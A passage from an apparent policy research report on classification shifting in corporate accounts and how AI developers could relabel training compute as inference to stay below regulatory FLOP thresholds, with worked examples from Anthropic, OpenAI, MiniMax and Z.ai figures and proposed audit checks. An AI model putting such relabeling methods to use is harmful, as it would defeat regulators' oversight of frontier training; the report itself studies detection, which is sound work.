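| Other exclusions | −$1.73 | −$1.07 |
| Special items | +$0.56 | +$0.27 |

Exclusions as a whole became less likely to recur, but all of the improvement came from exclusions other than special items. Special items got worse: each dollar was once followed by 56 cents of extra income, as one might expect if restructuring saves money, but later by only 27 cents. This would happen if companies had begun to classify recurring costs as special items, because those costs would return and offset some of the savings.

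A weak economy could have the same effect, since restructuring may save less when sales are falling. But Kolev and colleagues found that the worst special items in the later period belonged to companies that had cut other exclusions. They also repeated the analysis for 1991 to 1998, before the SEC intervened, and found no comparable change.

The averages don't suggest a large shift of recurring costs into special items. Special items averaged 2.5 cents per share before mid-2001 and 2.4 cents afterward, while other exclusions fell from 1.7 cents to 1.3. A large shift should have raised the average for special items, unless genuine special items shrank at the same time.

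Part of the overall improvement in the full sample may come from companies entering or leaving the data. Among companies with data for at least 22 of the 26 quarters, the improvement was small and statistically insignificant (t = 0.90). Even in this group, though, other exclusions improved and special items got worse, so the change in what companies excluded is better established than the overall improvement.

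Some companies stopped reporting adjusted figures. Kolev and colleagues identified 28 that had excluded something in more than half of the earlier quarters and excluded nothing in the later ones. Before mid-2001, each dollar these companies excluded preceded $1.71 of later expenses, compared with 41 cents at other companies. They had also been less open, since in a small set of press releases the researchers could reconcile the adjusted figure with official profit for 55% of them, compared with 71% of similar companies. The group is tiny, but the results suggest that most of the companies that stopped had misleading figures, rather than being honest companies that found the new rules too much trouble.

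It is hard to tell how much of this was due to the reconciliations, though the study is good evidence about SEC pressure as a whole. It compares quarters before and after mid-2001, when the SEC began to scrutinize adjusted figures publicly. The SEC issued a formal warning that December. In January 2002 it brought a case against Trump Hotels & Casino Resorts over a misleading earnings release, and the company's shares did about 10% worse than expected that day. About half of the later quarters had passed before Regulation G took effect. Other parts of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, including new requirements for internal controls, also arrived in this period.

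### Limits on the word "nonrecurring"

Along with Regulation G, the SEC adopted a stricter rule for documents that companies file with it. A company may not exclude a cost from adjusted profit as nonrecurring, infrequent or unusual if it had a similar cost in the previous two years or is reasonably likely to have one in the next two. Eastman Kodak reported "nonrecurring" losses in ten years out of twelve, so it almost certainly could not have excluded them on that basis under this rule.

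But the rule restricts only how a company describes a cost. The SEC's *Non-GAAP Financial Measures* (2021), a set of staff answers last updated in December 2022, says that a company may still exclude a cost that fails the two-year test if it doesn't call the cost nonrecurring. The simple company could exclude "restructuring costs" every year, as long as the resulting figure wasn't misleading.

The staff have tried to close this gap by saying more about what is misleading. A company may break Regulation G if it excludes normal, recurring cash expenses that it needs to run its business, and an expense can count as recurring even if it occurs only occasionally and irregularly. It may also break the rule if it excludes one-off losses but keeps one-off gains. If it excludes a charge this year but did not exclude similar charges before, it must disclose and explain the change, and may have to recalculate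 its earlier figures.

The staff also believe that some measures would mislead investors no matter how much detail came with them. Reconciliations, by contrast, are based on the idea that investors can judge an adjustment for themselves once they see it. The staff's position makes sense when a company admits to an exclusion, but it helps less when the company has hidden an ordinary expense under an acceptable label. At DXC, it took an SEC investigation to establish that this had happened.

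### Research on its own line in China

Regulation G drew attention to exclusions that companies would have preferred to hide. China's 2018 rule instead made research spending, which companies were happy to show, more prominent by moving it from the notes to its own line of the income statement.

Mohanram and colleagues compared the three years before the change with the three years starting in 2018, using 15,618 company-years from nonfinancial companies that reported some research. Average research expense rose by 20%, from 1.86% of assets to 2.24%, while other selling and administrative expenses rose by 8%. Companies also became more likely to report at least some research, perhaps because a zero stands out on its own line.

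Their regression estimate of the increase is much higher, at 0.68% of assets (t = 19.57). The regression includes a term for each year and another for the whole period after the change. These terms overlap, so it is unclear exactly which years the estimate compares, and the raw averages are easier to interpret.

All listed companies had to switch in the same year, so there is no unaffected group to show what would have happened without the rule. The nearest substitute is to compare state-owned companies with the others. Managers of state-owned companies have less reason to impress investors, because the state doesn't judge them on share prices. Average research expense rose by 6% at state-owned companies and by 24% at the others. We would expect this difference if managers were trying to please investors, though privately owned companies may have been expanding their research faster anyway.

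The increase was also larger at companies with high-tech certification. Mohanram and colleagues treat certification as a sign of pressure from investors and peers, but it also brings the InnoCom tax cut, so these companies had a tax reason to report more research. A 2015 tax policy made it easier to classify costs as research, which may have inflated the first year's figures and made the later rise look too small. In 2018 China extended a larger tax deduction for research to most companies, which could have made the rise look too large.

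Mohanram and colleagues counted patent applications to test whether the extra research was real. After the change, companies filed fewer applications for a given amount of reported research, as would be expected if some of that research was actually office costs. But the drop could also have come from the government's new emphasis on the quality of patents over their number, or from companies spending real money on poor projects. The revised figures for 2017 are still better evidence of relabeling.

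Investors seem to have become more skeptical. Before the change, additional research expense equal to 1% of assets was associated with a Tobin's Q about 0.19 higher. Afterward, the difference was only about 0.09. The association did not weaken significantly for state-owned companies. For companies on the Shenzhen exchange, reported research also became a weaker predictor of visits from institutional investors, though this result is only marginally significant (t = −1.74).

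Chinese share prices fell over the period, which could explain some of the drop in Tobin's Q. If investors discounted reported research because they suspected exaggeration, companies that reported honestly probably lost market value too.

An AI developer near a compute threshold wants to report a low figure for training compute, so a rule that made the figure more prominent would give the developer more reason to record training as something else.

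### An operating profit that includes special items

IFRS 18, the IASB standard that takes effect in 2027, will require companies to classify income and expenses as operating, investing, financing, income tax or discontinued operations. Operating is the default category, so it includes restructuring costs and other unusual items that don't belong in the other four.

IFRS 18 removes one reason to shift expenses, because it deducts special items when calculating operating profit. The simple company raised its core earnings by moving 3 into special items, but its operating profit under IFRS 18 would be 10 before and after the move. Under a bonus or loan contract that used this figure, the manager would gain nothing from relabeling the expense.

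A manager could still raise operating profit by moving an expense out of the operating category, for example to discontinued operations, where Barua, Lin and Sbaraglia found signs of shifting in older accounts. The standard also treats some income and expenses differently if a company's main businesses include investing or lending to customers, and deciding whether they do takes some judgment.

Companies may still announce their own profit figures, which IFRS 18 calls management-defined performance measures. A company that uses them must explain in a note how it calculates each one and why it is useful, and reconcile it with the closest subtotal in the standard. It must also show the tax effect of each adjustment and explain any change in the calculation.

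Auditors have to check this note because it is part of the accounts, whereas companies usually publish a Regulation G reconciliation in an unaudited press release. An auditor who traces the 8 in special items to invoices might find the misplaced 3. But the auditor doesn't have to agree that the measure is sensible, and the IASB dropped a plan to define "unusual" income and expenses. A company can therefore still choose which costs to leave out, and the auditor might still miss a wrong label in the note.

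The change to IFRS 18 should produce some useful evidence, because a company has to restate the previous year in its first annual accounts under the standard and reconcile each line with the version it published before. Researchers could compare the two versions, much as Mohanram and colleagues did with the Chinese figures for 2017. Most of these accounts will appear in early 2028, though half-year reports will show the new subtotals from mid-2027.

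### Why rows help to check columns

Most US companies group expenses by function, or purpose, such as production or research. Expenses can also be grouped by nature, or what the company bought, such as materials or employees' time. The FASB's *Disaggregation of Income Statement Expenses* (2024), or ASU 2024-03, requires public companies to combine the two groupings in a note. The lines on the income statement stay the same, according to Deloitte's *Frequently Asked Questions About ASU 2024-03 on Disaggregation of Income Statement Expenses*.

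For each relevant line, the company must show the amounts for inventory purchases, employee compensation, depreciation and amortization of intangible assets. A fifth category covers similar charges in oil and gas production. EY (2024) explains that investors had asked for the inventory figure so they could see how the cost of materials affects gross margin.

To see what such a grid adds, suppose the simple company's costs are the same as last year's, except that a manager moves 3 of factory wages into research. Gross margin rises from 40% to 43%. The arrows mark the changes from last year's accounts.

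| | Cost of goods sold | Research | Other administrative | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Materials | 30 | 1 | 0 | 31 |
| Wages | 20 → 17 | 7 → 10 | 9 | 36 |
| Depreciation | 6 | 1 | 2 | 9 |
| Other | 4 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| **Total** | **60 → 57** | **10 → 13** | **15** | **85** |

The bottom row alone shows production costs down 5% and research costs up 30%, which an investor could take to mean that the factory had become more efficient and the company had invested more in new products. The full grid makes this less plausible because it shows that the factory used as much material as before but apparently needed 15% less labor, while research wages rose 43% and the total wage bill didn't change. The company may really have moved some engineers from the factory to the laboratory, but an investor would know to ask about it and an auditor would know to check the timesheets.

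The manager could try to hide the move by shifting 5% of every production cost to research: 1.5 of materials, 1 of wages, 0.3 of depreciation and 0.2 of other costs. The factory's costs would keep their usual proportions, but research would appear to have used 2.5 of materials instead of 1, which might look even stranger.

The grid works because its row totals are easier to verify than its columns. Payroll records and suppliers' invoices show how much a company spent on wages and materials. Deciding what an expense was for is subjective and can take a lot of judgment, as Forvis Mazars' *Details on FASB's New Public Company Expense Disclosures* points out.

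In the US version, the "other" row holds whatever remains in each line after the five categories. Companies must describe this remainder in words but don't have to break it down into amounts, according to RubinBrown's *FASB Issues Guidance on the Disaggregation of Income Statement Expenses* (2024). Rented computing isn't one of the five categories. If a developer that rents its chips moved computing costs from research to cost of revenue, readers could work out by subtraction that the remainder had shrunk in research and grown in cost of revenue, but not how much of either remainder was computing.

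IFRS 18 has a similar requirement for companies that sort expenses by function, with its own list of five: depreciation, amortization, employee benefits, impairments and inventory write-downs. It would reveal the shift in factory wages, but companies wouldn't have to disclose the cost of materials, so readers would have less to compare the wages with. Rented computing is missing from this list too.

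Companies also have some choice over how they fill in the US grid. KPMG's *Disaggregation of income statement expenses* explains that they can report inventory purchases either as they incur the costs or as they expense them. Under the first method, the figure includes materials in goods the company hasn't sold yet, so two companies with identical factories could report different amounts.

ASU 2024-03 applies to annual accounts for years beginning after December 15, 2026, and to interim reports in years beginning after December 15, 2027, according to KPMG's *Disaggregation of Income Statement Expenses (DISE)* (2025). CFO Dive reported that the FASB clarified the wording for companies whose accounting year differs from the calendar year but did not postpone the rule. A company that uses the calendar year will publish its first required grid in early 2028.

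It may be another year before the grid is much use for spotting a move between lines. RubinBrown notes that companies don't have to apply the rule to earlier years. A company that starts with 2027 will have no 2026 grid for comparison, so if a manager relabels costs before or during 2027, the first published grid will already use the new labels. Readers will first be able to compare two full years for such a company in early 2029.

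### The price of more detail

The FASB considered a full breakdown of expenses by nature but settled for five categories after companies and others commented on the proposal, according to Forvis Mazars. Reporting even five categories takes work, because wages that go into unsold goods become an expense only when the company sells them. A factory's payroll records show what each employee earned, but the company has to trace those wages through inventory to work out how much belongs in cost of goods sold.

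The evidence so far, from 2025 and 2026, is about preparation and doesn't show whether the grid will reduce misclassification. Deloitte (2026) devotes part of an implementation guide to the internal controls companies will need. Deloitte was still adding answers to its list of common questions on September 30, three months before many companies' first year under the rule.

Publishing more detail can also help competitors and suppliers. A supplier that learns materials make up half of a company's production costs can better judge how much a price increase would hurt the company. A rival could estimate how much the company pays its researchers. Shen suggested that some companies may already hide research spending from competitors, and they might respond to a finer breakdown by making their labels vaguer.

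More lines also give managers more figures to make look better. The Chinese rule added only one line, and companies under pressure from their peers appear to have moved costs onto it. A grid is harder to falsify because a false entry in one cell usually distorts another, but only if someone can check the amounts in the rows. Dividing "other" into ten kinds of research would give managers ten more labels without making any of them easier to verify.

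Companies could protect commercial secrets by giving the detail to a regulator instead of the public. Britain's additional information form and Section G of the US tax form already collect such detail for research claims. This would keep the detail from competitors but also from investors, who in China seem to have noticed the exaggeration on their own.

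## How do AI developers' financial statements classify compute?

No AI developer has yet had to publish the table of expenses that US rules will soon require, but in 2026 outsiders got their first detailed look at four developers' accounts. Anthropic reports its compute costs on a single line. OpenAI sorts costs by purpose, so its compute costs appear on several lines. Two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, give enough detail for outsiders to separate compute costs for research from those for serving customers.

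### One line for all of Anthropic's compute

A company files a Form S-1 with the SEC before it first sells shares to the US public. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) became public on October 26, and its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) followed a week later.

Anthropic's "compute and infrastructure" expense rose from $2.334 billion in the first half of 2025 to $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). *Anthropic*, a company profile by the research firm Sacra, puts the expense at $9.863 billion in the third quarter alone. *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) reports that compute costs rose 64% from the first quarter to the second, so the half-year figure can be split by quarter.

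| 2026 | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue per dollar of compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First quarter | $4.7 billion | about $3.4 billion | 1.40 |
| Second quarter | $11.6 billion | about $5.6 billion | 2.08 |
| Third quarter | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | 1.72 |

*Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) explains that Anthropic calls the last column "compute efficiency". Sacra points out that the expense in this ratio covers more than serving customers, so the ratio doesn't establish a gross margin. Anthropic could improve it by running fewer experiments, even if each answer to a customer cost as much as before.

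With all compute on one line, relabeling training as inference would not change Anthropic's income statement, but readers can't tell from that line how much was spent on each.

The efficiency ratio fell in the third quarter mainly because Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term compute, which costs more than compute under its long-term contracts. A company that wanted to make its results look better might have classified this spending as a special item and left it out of adjusted profit. According to Sacra, Anthropic's adjusted profit leaves out share-based pay and donations of shares, but not the short-term compute. Leaving out the whole $5 billion would have raised the adjusted operating margin from 15% to about 44%.

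### What an 85% margin would imply

Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, a newsletter from the news site The Information, gives Anthropic a far higher margin than any of these figures suggest. This is probably the "inference gross margin" that analysts at SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, discussed the day after the filing. According to 许's *SemiAnalysis解读Anthropic招股书*, the analysts put this margin at 85% by their own method and a separate "compute margin" at 41%. 许 warns that the two are not interchangeable.

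An inference margin normally means the share of revenue left after paying to run models for customers. If an 85% margin applied to the whole first half of 2026, serving customers cost Anthropic about $2.4 billion, and the other $6.5 billion of the compute line went to research, training and anything else the line covers. At 75%, the split would be $4.1 billion and $4.9 billion. Any estimate of the margin therefore implies an estimate of how much Anthropic spent on the rest of its compute.

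The 85% is about twice the 40% gross margin for 2025 that The Information reported from Anthropic's own projections. Such a rapid improvement is possible. 许 reports that revenue per megawatt of inference capacity rose from about $16 million to more than $60 million in a year. If a megawatt cost the same in both years, serving costs would have fallen from 60% of revenue to about 16%. The two margins would then be consistent, but only if both use the same definition of serving costs.

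### Renting, leasing and buying the same chips

Until recently, Anthropic mostly bought computing as a service from companies such as Amazon and Google, and recorded the expense as the capacity became available. It is now leasing more equipment directly, partly through $161 billion of five-year leases with the chip company Broadcom. Strauss and O'Reilly explain that Anthropic accounts for these leases more like investments in equipment, spreading the cost over time.

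The change can be large even if the chips do the same work. Suppose a developer pays 100 a year for five years to use a cluster. If it buys a cloud service, it records an expense of 100 each year. If it has a finance lease, which US rules treat much like a purchase on credit, it records an asset and a debt at the start. Each year it then records part of the asset's value as an expense and records interest on the debt separately. The table assumes an interest rate of 8% and payments at the end of each year.

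| | Cloud service | Finance lease |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equipment or service cost, year 1 | 100 | 80 |
| Interest, year 1 | 0 | 32 |
| **Total cost, year 1** | **100** | **112** |
| **Total cost, year 5** | **100** | **87** |
| **Total over five years** | **500** | **500** |

The lease raises the total cost in the first year, lowers it in the last, and moves part of it from operating expenses to interest. If the cluster earns revenue of 150 a year and the developer leaves interest out of its compute line, its compute efficiency rises from 1.5 to about 1.9. EBITDA improves even more because it excludes both parts of the lease cost. Under US rules, the developer might instead have an operating lease, which would normally keep the cost at 100 a year within operating expenses.

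Anthropic is also starting to buy some chips for data centers that other companies operate. Chips and related equipment make up about 80% of a data center's cost, according to Tully, but Anthropic's capital spending was only $482 million in the first half of 2026, so most of the effect on its accounts is still to come. Anyone using its compute line to compare the amount of computation in 2026 and 2028 will have to adjust for the new contracts.

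### OpenAI's costs, sorted by purpose

OpenAI has not published its accounts, but *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026) reported figures from its audited statements, which the Financial Times verified. They show how much of each expense OpenAI paid to Microsoft, its main supplier of compute.

| 2025 | Total | Paid to Microsoft | Microsoft's share |
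| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Research and development | $19.18 billion | $10.59 billion | 55% |
| Cost of revenue | $7.50 billion | $6.05 billion | 81% |
| Sales and marketing | $5.73 billion | $0.53 billion | 9% |
| General and administrative | $1.57 billion | $0.04 billion | 3% |
| **Total** | **$34.0 billion** | **$17.2 billion** | **51%** |

This comes closer than Anthropic's single line to separating training from serving. Zitron believes the $10.59 billion was most likely the cost of training OpenAI's models, which can be right only if "training" includes experiments. The Microsoft column may include services other than compute, and it leaves out whatever OpenAI rented from other companies.

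The accounts give OpenAI a gross margin of 43% for 2025, which depends partly on where the company records the cost of serving free ChatGPT users. Zitron's figures don't show where it does so. The cost arguably belongs in cost of revenue, because subscribers pay for the same service, but it could also arguably count as marketing, because free use persuades some people to subscribe. Moving $2 billion of it from cost of revenue to marketing would raise the gross margin to 58% and leave the operating loss at $20.9 billion.

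If OpenAI recorded free use as marketing, Microsoft charged it at most $527 million for that use, about a twelfth of the Microsoft charges in OpenAI's cost of revenue. That seems low for a product with so many free users, so OpenAI probably recorded much of the cost elsewhere, although other cloud companies may have supplied some of the compute. Treating free answers as marketing is also harder to justify if OpenAI earns money from them directly, and Sacra reports that it has begun testing advertisements in ChatGPT's free version.

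### The same sale in two sets of books

Anthropic and OpenAI have also accounted differently for sales of their models through cloud companies. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains that Anthropic records everything the customer pays as revenue, then records the compute and the cloud company's share as expenses. Before 2026, OpenAI recorded only its 20% share of sales through Microsoft and did not pay for the compute.

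If a customer paid $100 for each developer's model, Anthropic would therefore report $100 of revenue and, say, $40 of compute expense, while OpenAI would report $20 of revenue and no compute expense, even if the chips did the same work. Epoch AI estimates that including or excluding this compute could change its figures for the two developers by 10% to 25%. OpenAI and Microsoft renegotiated their agreement in April 2026, and OpenAI no longer receives a share of these sales.

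The difference between the accounts is unsurprising because the contracts also differed, and it is not evidence that either developer manipulated its figures. Neither has published enough years of accounts for anyone to test for classification shifting.

### How Epoch AI separates research from serving

MiniMax and Z.ai went public in Hong Kong in January 2026, and their prospectuses give more detail on their costs. Epoch AI used these documents and press reports about Anthropic to break down each company's expenses.

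| Millions of dollars | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January to September 2025 | Z.ai, January to June 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | 4,500 | 53 | 27 |
| Research compute | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Inference compute | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Staff and other costs | 2,900 | 134 | 120 |
| **Total expenses** | **9,700** | **314** | **312** |

For the Chinese companies, Epoch AI took the compute figures from specific pages of their prospectuses. For Anthropic, it had to infer them, and it calls its estimates "somewhat speculative". The Information had reported expected revenue of $4.5 billion and an EBITDA loss of $5.2 billion, which together imply expenses of $9.7 billion. A gross margin of 40% puts the cost of sales at 60% of revenue, or $2.7 billion, and Epoch AI assumed that all of this was inference compute. It treated the $4.1 billion that Anthropic reportedly spent on training as research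 compute, and the remaining expenses as staff and other costs.

Anthropic's filing can be used to check Epoch AI's estimate of total compute spending in 2025. Compute and infrastructure cost $4.4 billion in the first nine months. Revenue in the last quarter was about $2.0 billion and compute efficiency was just under 0.7, so the quarter's compute cost about $3.0 billion. The total for the year was therefore roughly $7.4 billion, compared with Epoch AI's $6.8 billion. The estimate was reasonably close, especially as the filing's figure may include infrastructure that Epoch AI did not count. But the filing reports this spending on a single line, so it can't be used to confirm that 60% of the compute went to research.

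The prospectus figures have problems too. Denain and Wu point out that Z.ai's research compute figure includes only fees to outside suppliers, not hardware that Z.ai owns. If the company replaced rented chips with its own, its reported research compute would fall even if it ran the same experiments. Epoch AI's figures for MiniMax also conflict. The table gives $142 million of research compute for nine months, while Denain and Wu use $141 million for the full year ending on the same date. Either at least one figure is wrong or they cover different costs.

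A company's total research spending doesn't show how much it spent on training a particular model. Denain and Wu had to estimate the cost of MiniMax's video model Hailuo 02, and their range is $5 million to $51 million. Final training runs make up 22.6% of MiniMax's research compute spending if the Hailuo models are included, and about 12% if they aren't.

### Why $20 million is not a number of FLOP

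To compare training runs with research budgets, Denain and Wu converted FLOP into dollars:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Peak speed is measured in operations per second, and there are 3,600 seconds in an hour. A regulator who had only a developer's accounts would have to use the formula in reverse to estimate compute from spending. Denain and Wu assume a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour and utilization of 15% to 35%. For the Nvidia chip in their main calculation, $20 million could pay for between 3.6 × 10^24 and 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP. The extremes are unlikely because they combine a low price with high utilization or a high price with low utilization, but the European threshold of 10^25 is well inside the range. Reinforcement learning would widen the range further because it tends to leave more of the chips' capacity unused.

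Price changes can distort comparisons of compute spending over time. Anthropic's compute costs rose 77% from the second quarter to the third. If the $5 billion of short-term compute cost twice the usual price, and the second quarter included none, the company bought only about 33% more compute.

It also has to pay for much of its capacity whether or not it uses it. According to Tully, in the original filing it could not cancel 70% by value of its $630 billion of infrastructure contracts. An idle chip adds to the compute expense without performing any operations. If a developer keeps spare chips for busy periods and trains models on them at night, it has to decide how much of their cost belongs to training. It could charge training for the hours it used, or count the whole cost as an expense of being ready for customers. Both methods are defensible, and the number of FLOP used for training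 is the same under either.

Developers are also hard to compare with one another. Anthropic reportedly spent 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025, but an OpenAI memo to investors estimated that Anthropic had about 75% as much data center capacity, measured in electrical power, at the end of the year. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have added capacity late in the year or used cheaper chips, that its chips may do less work per unit of power, or that the two figures may be based on different accounting. The capacity figure is also a competitor's estimate.

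Even a perfect conversion would give the total compute for a quarter or a year, whereas the legal thresholds apply to individual models. A developer may train several models in one year or spread the work on one model over two years.

### The case for disclosing tokens

Strauss and O'Reilly, who direct the AI Disclosures Project, argue that the SEC should require Anthropic and its competitors to report how many tokens their models process for customers, and the revenue and cost per token. Their precedent is the oil and gas industry, where producers must already report how much they produce, the average price they receive and the average cost of production.

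Strauss and O'Reilly worry that investors can't judge whether Anthropic's future computing capacity will pay for itself, even though they can see that its revenue is growing. Anthropic typically contracts for capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. Strauss and O'Reilly compare it to an airline, which has to pay for its aircraft whether or not the seats are full. They also object that Anthropic doesn't disclose how much of its contracted capacity is available or in use. Those figures would help readers account for idle chips.

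They also want the SEC to require Anthropic to disclose more about its dealings with suppliers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell Anthropic computing power, and over 40% of its revenue comes through their cloud marketplaces, but it doesn't report how much it pays each company or earns through each one.

Strauss and O'Reilly call for a common definition of a token, since revenue and costs per token would otherwise be hard to compare across companies. Comparing cost per token would also require a common definition of cost. Suppose a developer processes half of its tokens for free users and records that expense as marketing. If it divides only the cost of serving paying customers by the total number of tokens, its reported cost per token could be half the true figure. It could lower the figure further by recording some inference as research.

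This problem affects token volumes less, because a developer can count tokens without dividing any costs. Anthropic bills most of its usage-based sales by the token, so it should have invoices to support the count for those sales. Tokens that a developer generates for its own training have no invoices, although its systems could still log them. Published volumes could therefore help someone check the inference line of a compute ledger, if the developer reported paid, free and internal use separately.

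## Which of these safeguards would work for compute?

Published token counts would give outsiders one way to check a developer's inference figures. Accounting offers several other safeguards, but each depends on a condition that may not hold for compute. For example, tracing an expense to an invoice works because someone outside the company wrote the invoice, but a computing job often has no such document.

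| Safeguard | What it depends on | Does compute meet the condition? | Likely value against relabeling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reconciliation to an independently checked total | A total that outsiders can confirm | Partly: suppliers can confirm chip-hours, but operations are an estimate | Low alone, but other checks need it |
| Written allocation policy, with changes disclosed and past figures restated | Records that allow recalculation | Yes, if the developer keeps its job records | High for changed labels, low for labels that were always wrong |
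| Grid of hardware by purpose | Rows that are easier to verify than columns | Yes for clusters with one main use, less so for shared ones | Moderate |
| Sampled tracing of work to its result | A complete list of entries and evidence of their purpose | Mostly, if the developer keeps logs and outputs | High |
| Random enquiries | Many cases, including ones that look harmless | Few developers, but many jobs within each | High within a developer, low across the industry |
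| Certification by an officer | Clear rules, penalties and records that could expose a false statement | More in the EU than in California or New York, because its rules are clearer | Low alone |

The last column is a judgment based on the accounting evidence, which was itself mixed.

### A correct total with the wrong labels

In the ledger with a total of 34, moving 1.5 of synthetic data generation from training to inference left the total at 34. The same happens with any relabeling. If a developer takes x from training and adds it to inference, the two changes cancel out:

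(training − x) + research + evaluation + (inference + x) = total

A regulator could confirm the 34 exactly and still not know where the 1.5 belonged.

Checking the total is still worthwhile because it stops a developer from leaving work out of the ledger. Any compute moved out of training then has to appear on another line, where an auditor can look for it. Costs may have moved between lines in a similar way in company accounts, where Kolev and colleagues found that the quality of special items fell while that of other exclusions improved.

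Researchers studying how to verify international AI agreements have developed a more demanding version of this check, called compute accounting. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes it as measuring how much compute a developer used and checking that its declared uses account for a high fraction of the total. A verifier also has to confirm that the declared work happened, for instance by rerunning parts of it.

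*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) applies the idea to a developer that wants to prove it never trained a model above a FLOP threshold. The developer would show that its workloads add up to the full capacity of its data centers and that none of them contributed to such a training run. A matching total shows only that no workload is missing. To test the labels, the verifier also has to check what each workload contributed to.

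Even the total is hard to establish. Baker and colleagues explain that there is no simple way to tell from outside how fast a chip is calculating, since utilization can be anywhere from below 1% to about 90%. In one of their methods, the verifier counts chip-hours and works out how many the declared operations should have needed:

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × utilization)

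Suppose a developer declares 34 × 10^24 operations on chips with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, or 3.6 × 10^18 per hour. If the verifier assumes an efficient 40% utilization, the work should have taken about 24 million chip-hours. A developer that averaged 30% would have used about 31 million, so it could not account for a quarter of its chip-hours even with an honest ledger. Assuming a lower utilization would avoid this false alarm but make missing work harder to detect. Baker and colleagues suggest assuming a utilization that developers can achieve in practice, and helping less efficient developers reach it.

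Better chips might eventually provide a more reliable compute total. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) proposes chips that produce signed measurements of the computation in a training run. It treats classifying workloads, such as distinguishing pre-training from deployment, as a separate problem with its own technical requirements.

### How much compute should inference need?

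An auditor can use payroll records to predict a company's wage bill. Similarly, an auditor can predict the compute used for inference from the number of tokens processed and the model's active parameters, which are the ones it uses for a given token. In some designs, these are only a fraction of the total. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben et al.) gives a figure of roughly 2 operations per active parameter for each token.

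expected inference compute = 2 × active parameters × tokens

Suppose a developer serves one model with 10^11 active parameters, which processed 10^14 tokens for customers during the year according to the developer's usage records. The expected compute is 2 × 10^11 × 10^14, or 2 × 10^25 FLOP. If the developer recorded 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP as inference, it has 0.6 × 10^25 left to explain. That excess is 30% of the expected compute and more than half of the EU's upper threshold for a single model.

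There are several innocent explanations:

- **Long contexts.** The simple formula leaves out most of the work of relating each token to earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text. For the training of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues compare a simple estimate of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP with a detailed one of 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6%. Only about 5% of that training used very long texts, so the gap could be larger for a service whose customers submit whole books.
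- **Idle capacity.** Idle chips can inflate the ledger if the developer estimates operations by multiplying all its chip-hours by an assumed utilization.
- **Internal use.** Employees may use the model to write code or summarize documents, which customer records leave out. This explanation needs a closer look, because generating training data is also internal use.

After asking about each of these, an auditor might end up with the following reconciliation.

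| | 10^25 FLOP | Possible evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected from customer tokens | 2.00 | Invoices and usage logs |
| Long contexts | 0.20 | Statistics on text length |
| Employees' use of the model | 0.15 | Logs of internal accounts |
| Idle chips counted as working | 0.10 | Measured utilization |
| Still unexplained | 0.15 | |
| **Recorded as inference** | **2.60** | |

The unexplained 0.15 × 10^25 equals the amount of synthetic data compute in the relabeled ledger, so it could be enough to change a model's legal status. It could also be an estimation error, since the gap would disappear if long contexts added 0.35 × 10^25 instead of 0.20 × 10^25.

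Most developers serve several models, so the auditor has to do the calculation separately for each. If a tenth of the tokens went through a small model with 10^10 active parameters, the expected compute would be 1.82 × 10^25 instead of 2 × 10^25. The initial gap would then be 0.78 × 10^25, with no change in the ledger.

A gap therefore gives an auditor a reason to ask questions, but it doesn't prove what the chips were doing. A close match doesn't prove that the labels are right either, because a developer may need less compute than the formula predicts, for example if it saves and reuses calculations for repeated text. The expected figure would then be too high, and mislabeled compute could make up the difference.

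Baker and colleagues recommend responding gradually to ambiguous findings. The verifier first asks for clarification, then investigates the doubtful facility or activity more closely, for instance by sampling more of its work. More intrusive inspections come later. They were writing about international agreements, where a verifier might in extreme cases demand that a country switch off its computing clusters. Asking first and then sampling more would also suit an ordinary compute audit.

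### Which chips did the work?

The new US expense grid should help readers because payroll records and invoices can confirm its row totals. A compute grid could have a row for each group of chips and a column for each purpose. Cloud bills or electricity meters could help confirm how much each group was used.

Suppose the developer with a total of 34 has a large training cluster, several sites that serve customers, and a shared cluster for mixed workloads. It generated its synthetic data on the shared cluster and recorded that compute as inference. The arrows show the relabeling's effect, in units of 10^24 FLOP.

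| | Training | Research and evaluation | Inference | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training cluster | 9 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Shared cluster | 1.5 → 0 | 2.5 | 4 → 5.5 | 8 |
| Customer sites | 0 | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| **Total** | **10.5 → 9** | **3.5** | **20 → 21.5** | **34** |

The relabeling adds only 7.5% to the developer's total inference, but 38% to inference on the shared cluster. An auditor could compare the cluster's reported inference of 5.5 with the customer traffic it handled.

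The grid is less helpful if most clusters are shared. Erben and colleagues note that developers can't currently measure each process's utilization when several run on the same chip. Moving work that counts toward the threshold onto separate hardware would solve this, but might slow communication between chips. It seems excessive to make developers reorganize their data centers just to simplify an audit, so it would be better to use the grid to decide which clusters auditors sample most heavily.

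The rows also shouldn't be too detailed. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, hardware fails about every 30 minutes, so Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators accept averages for a whole cluster instead of logs for every chip.

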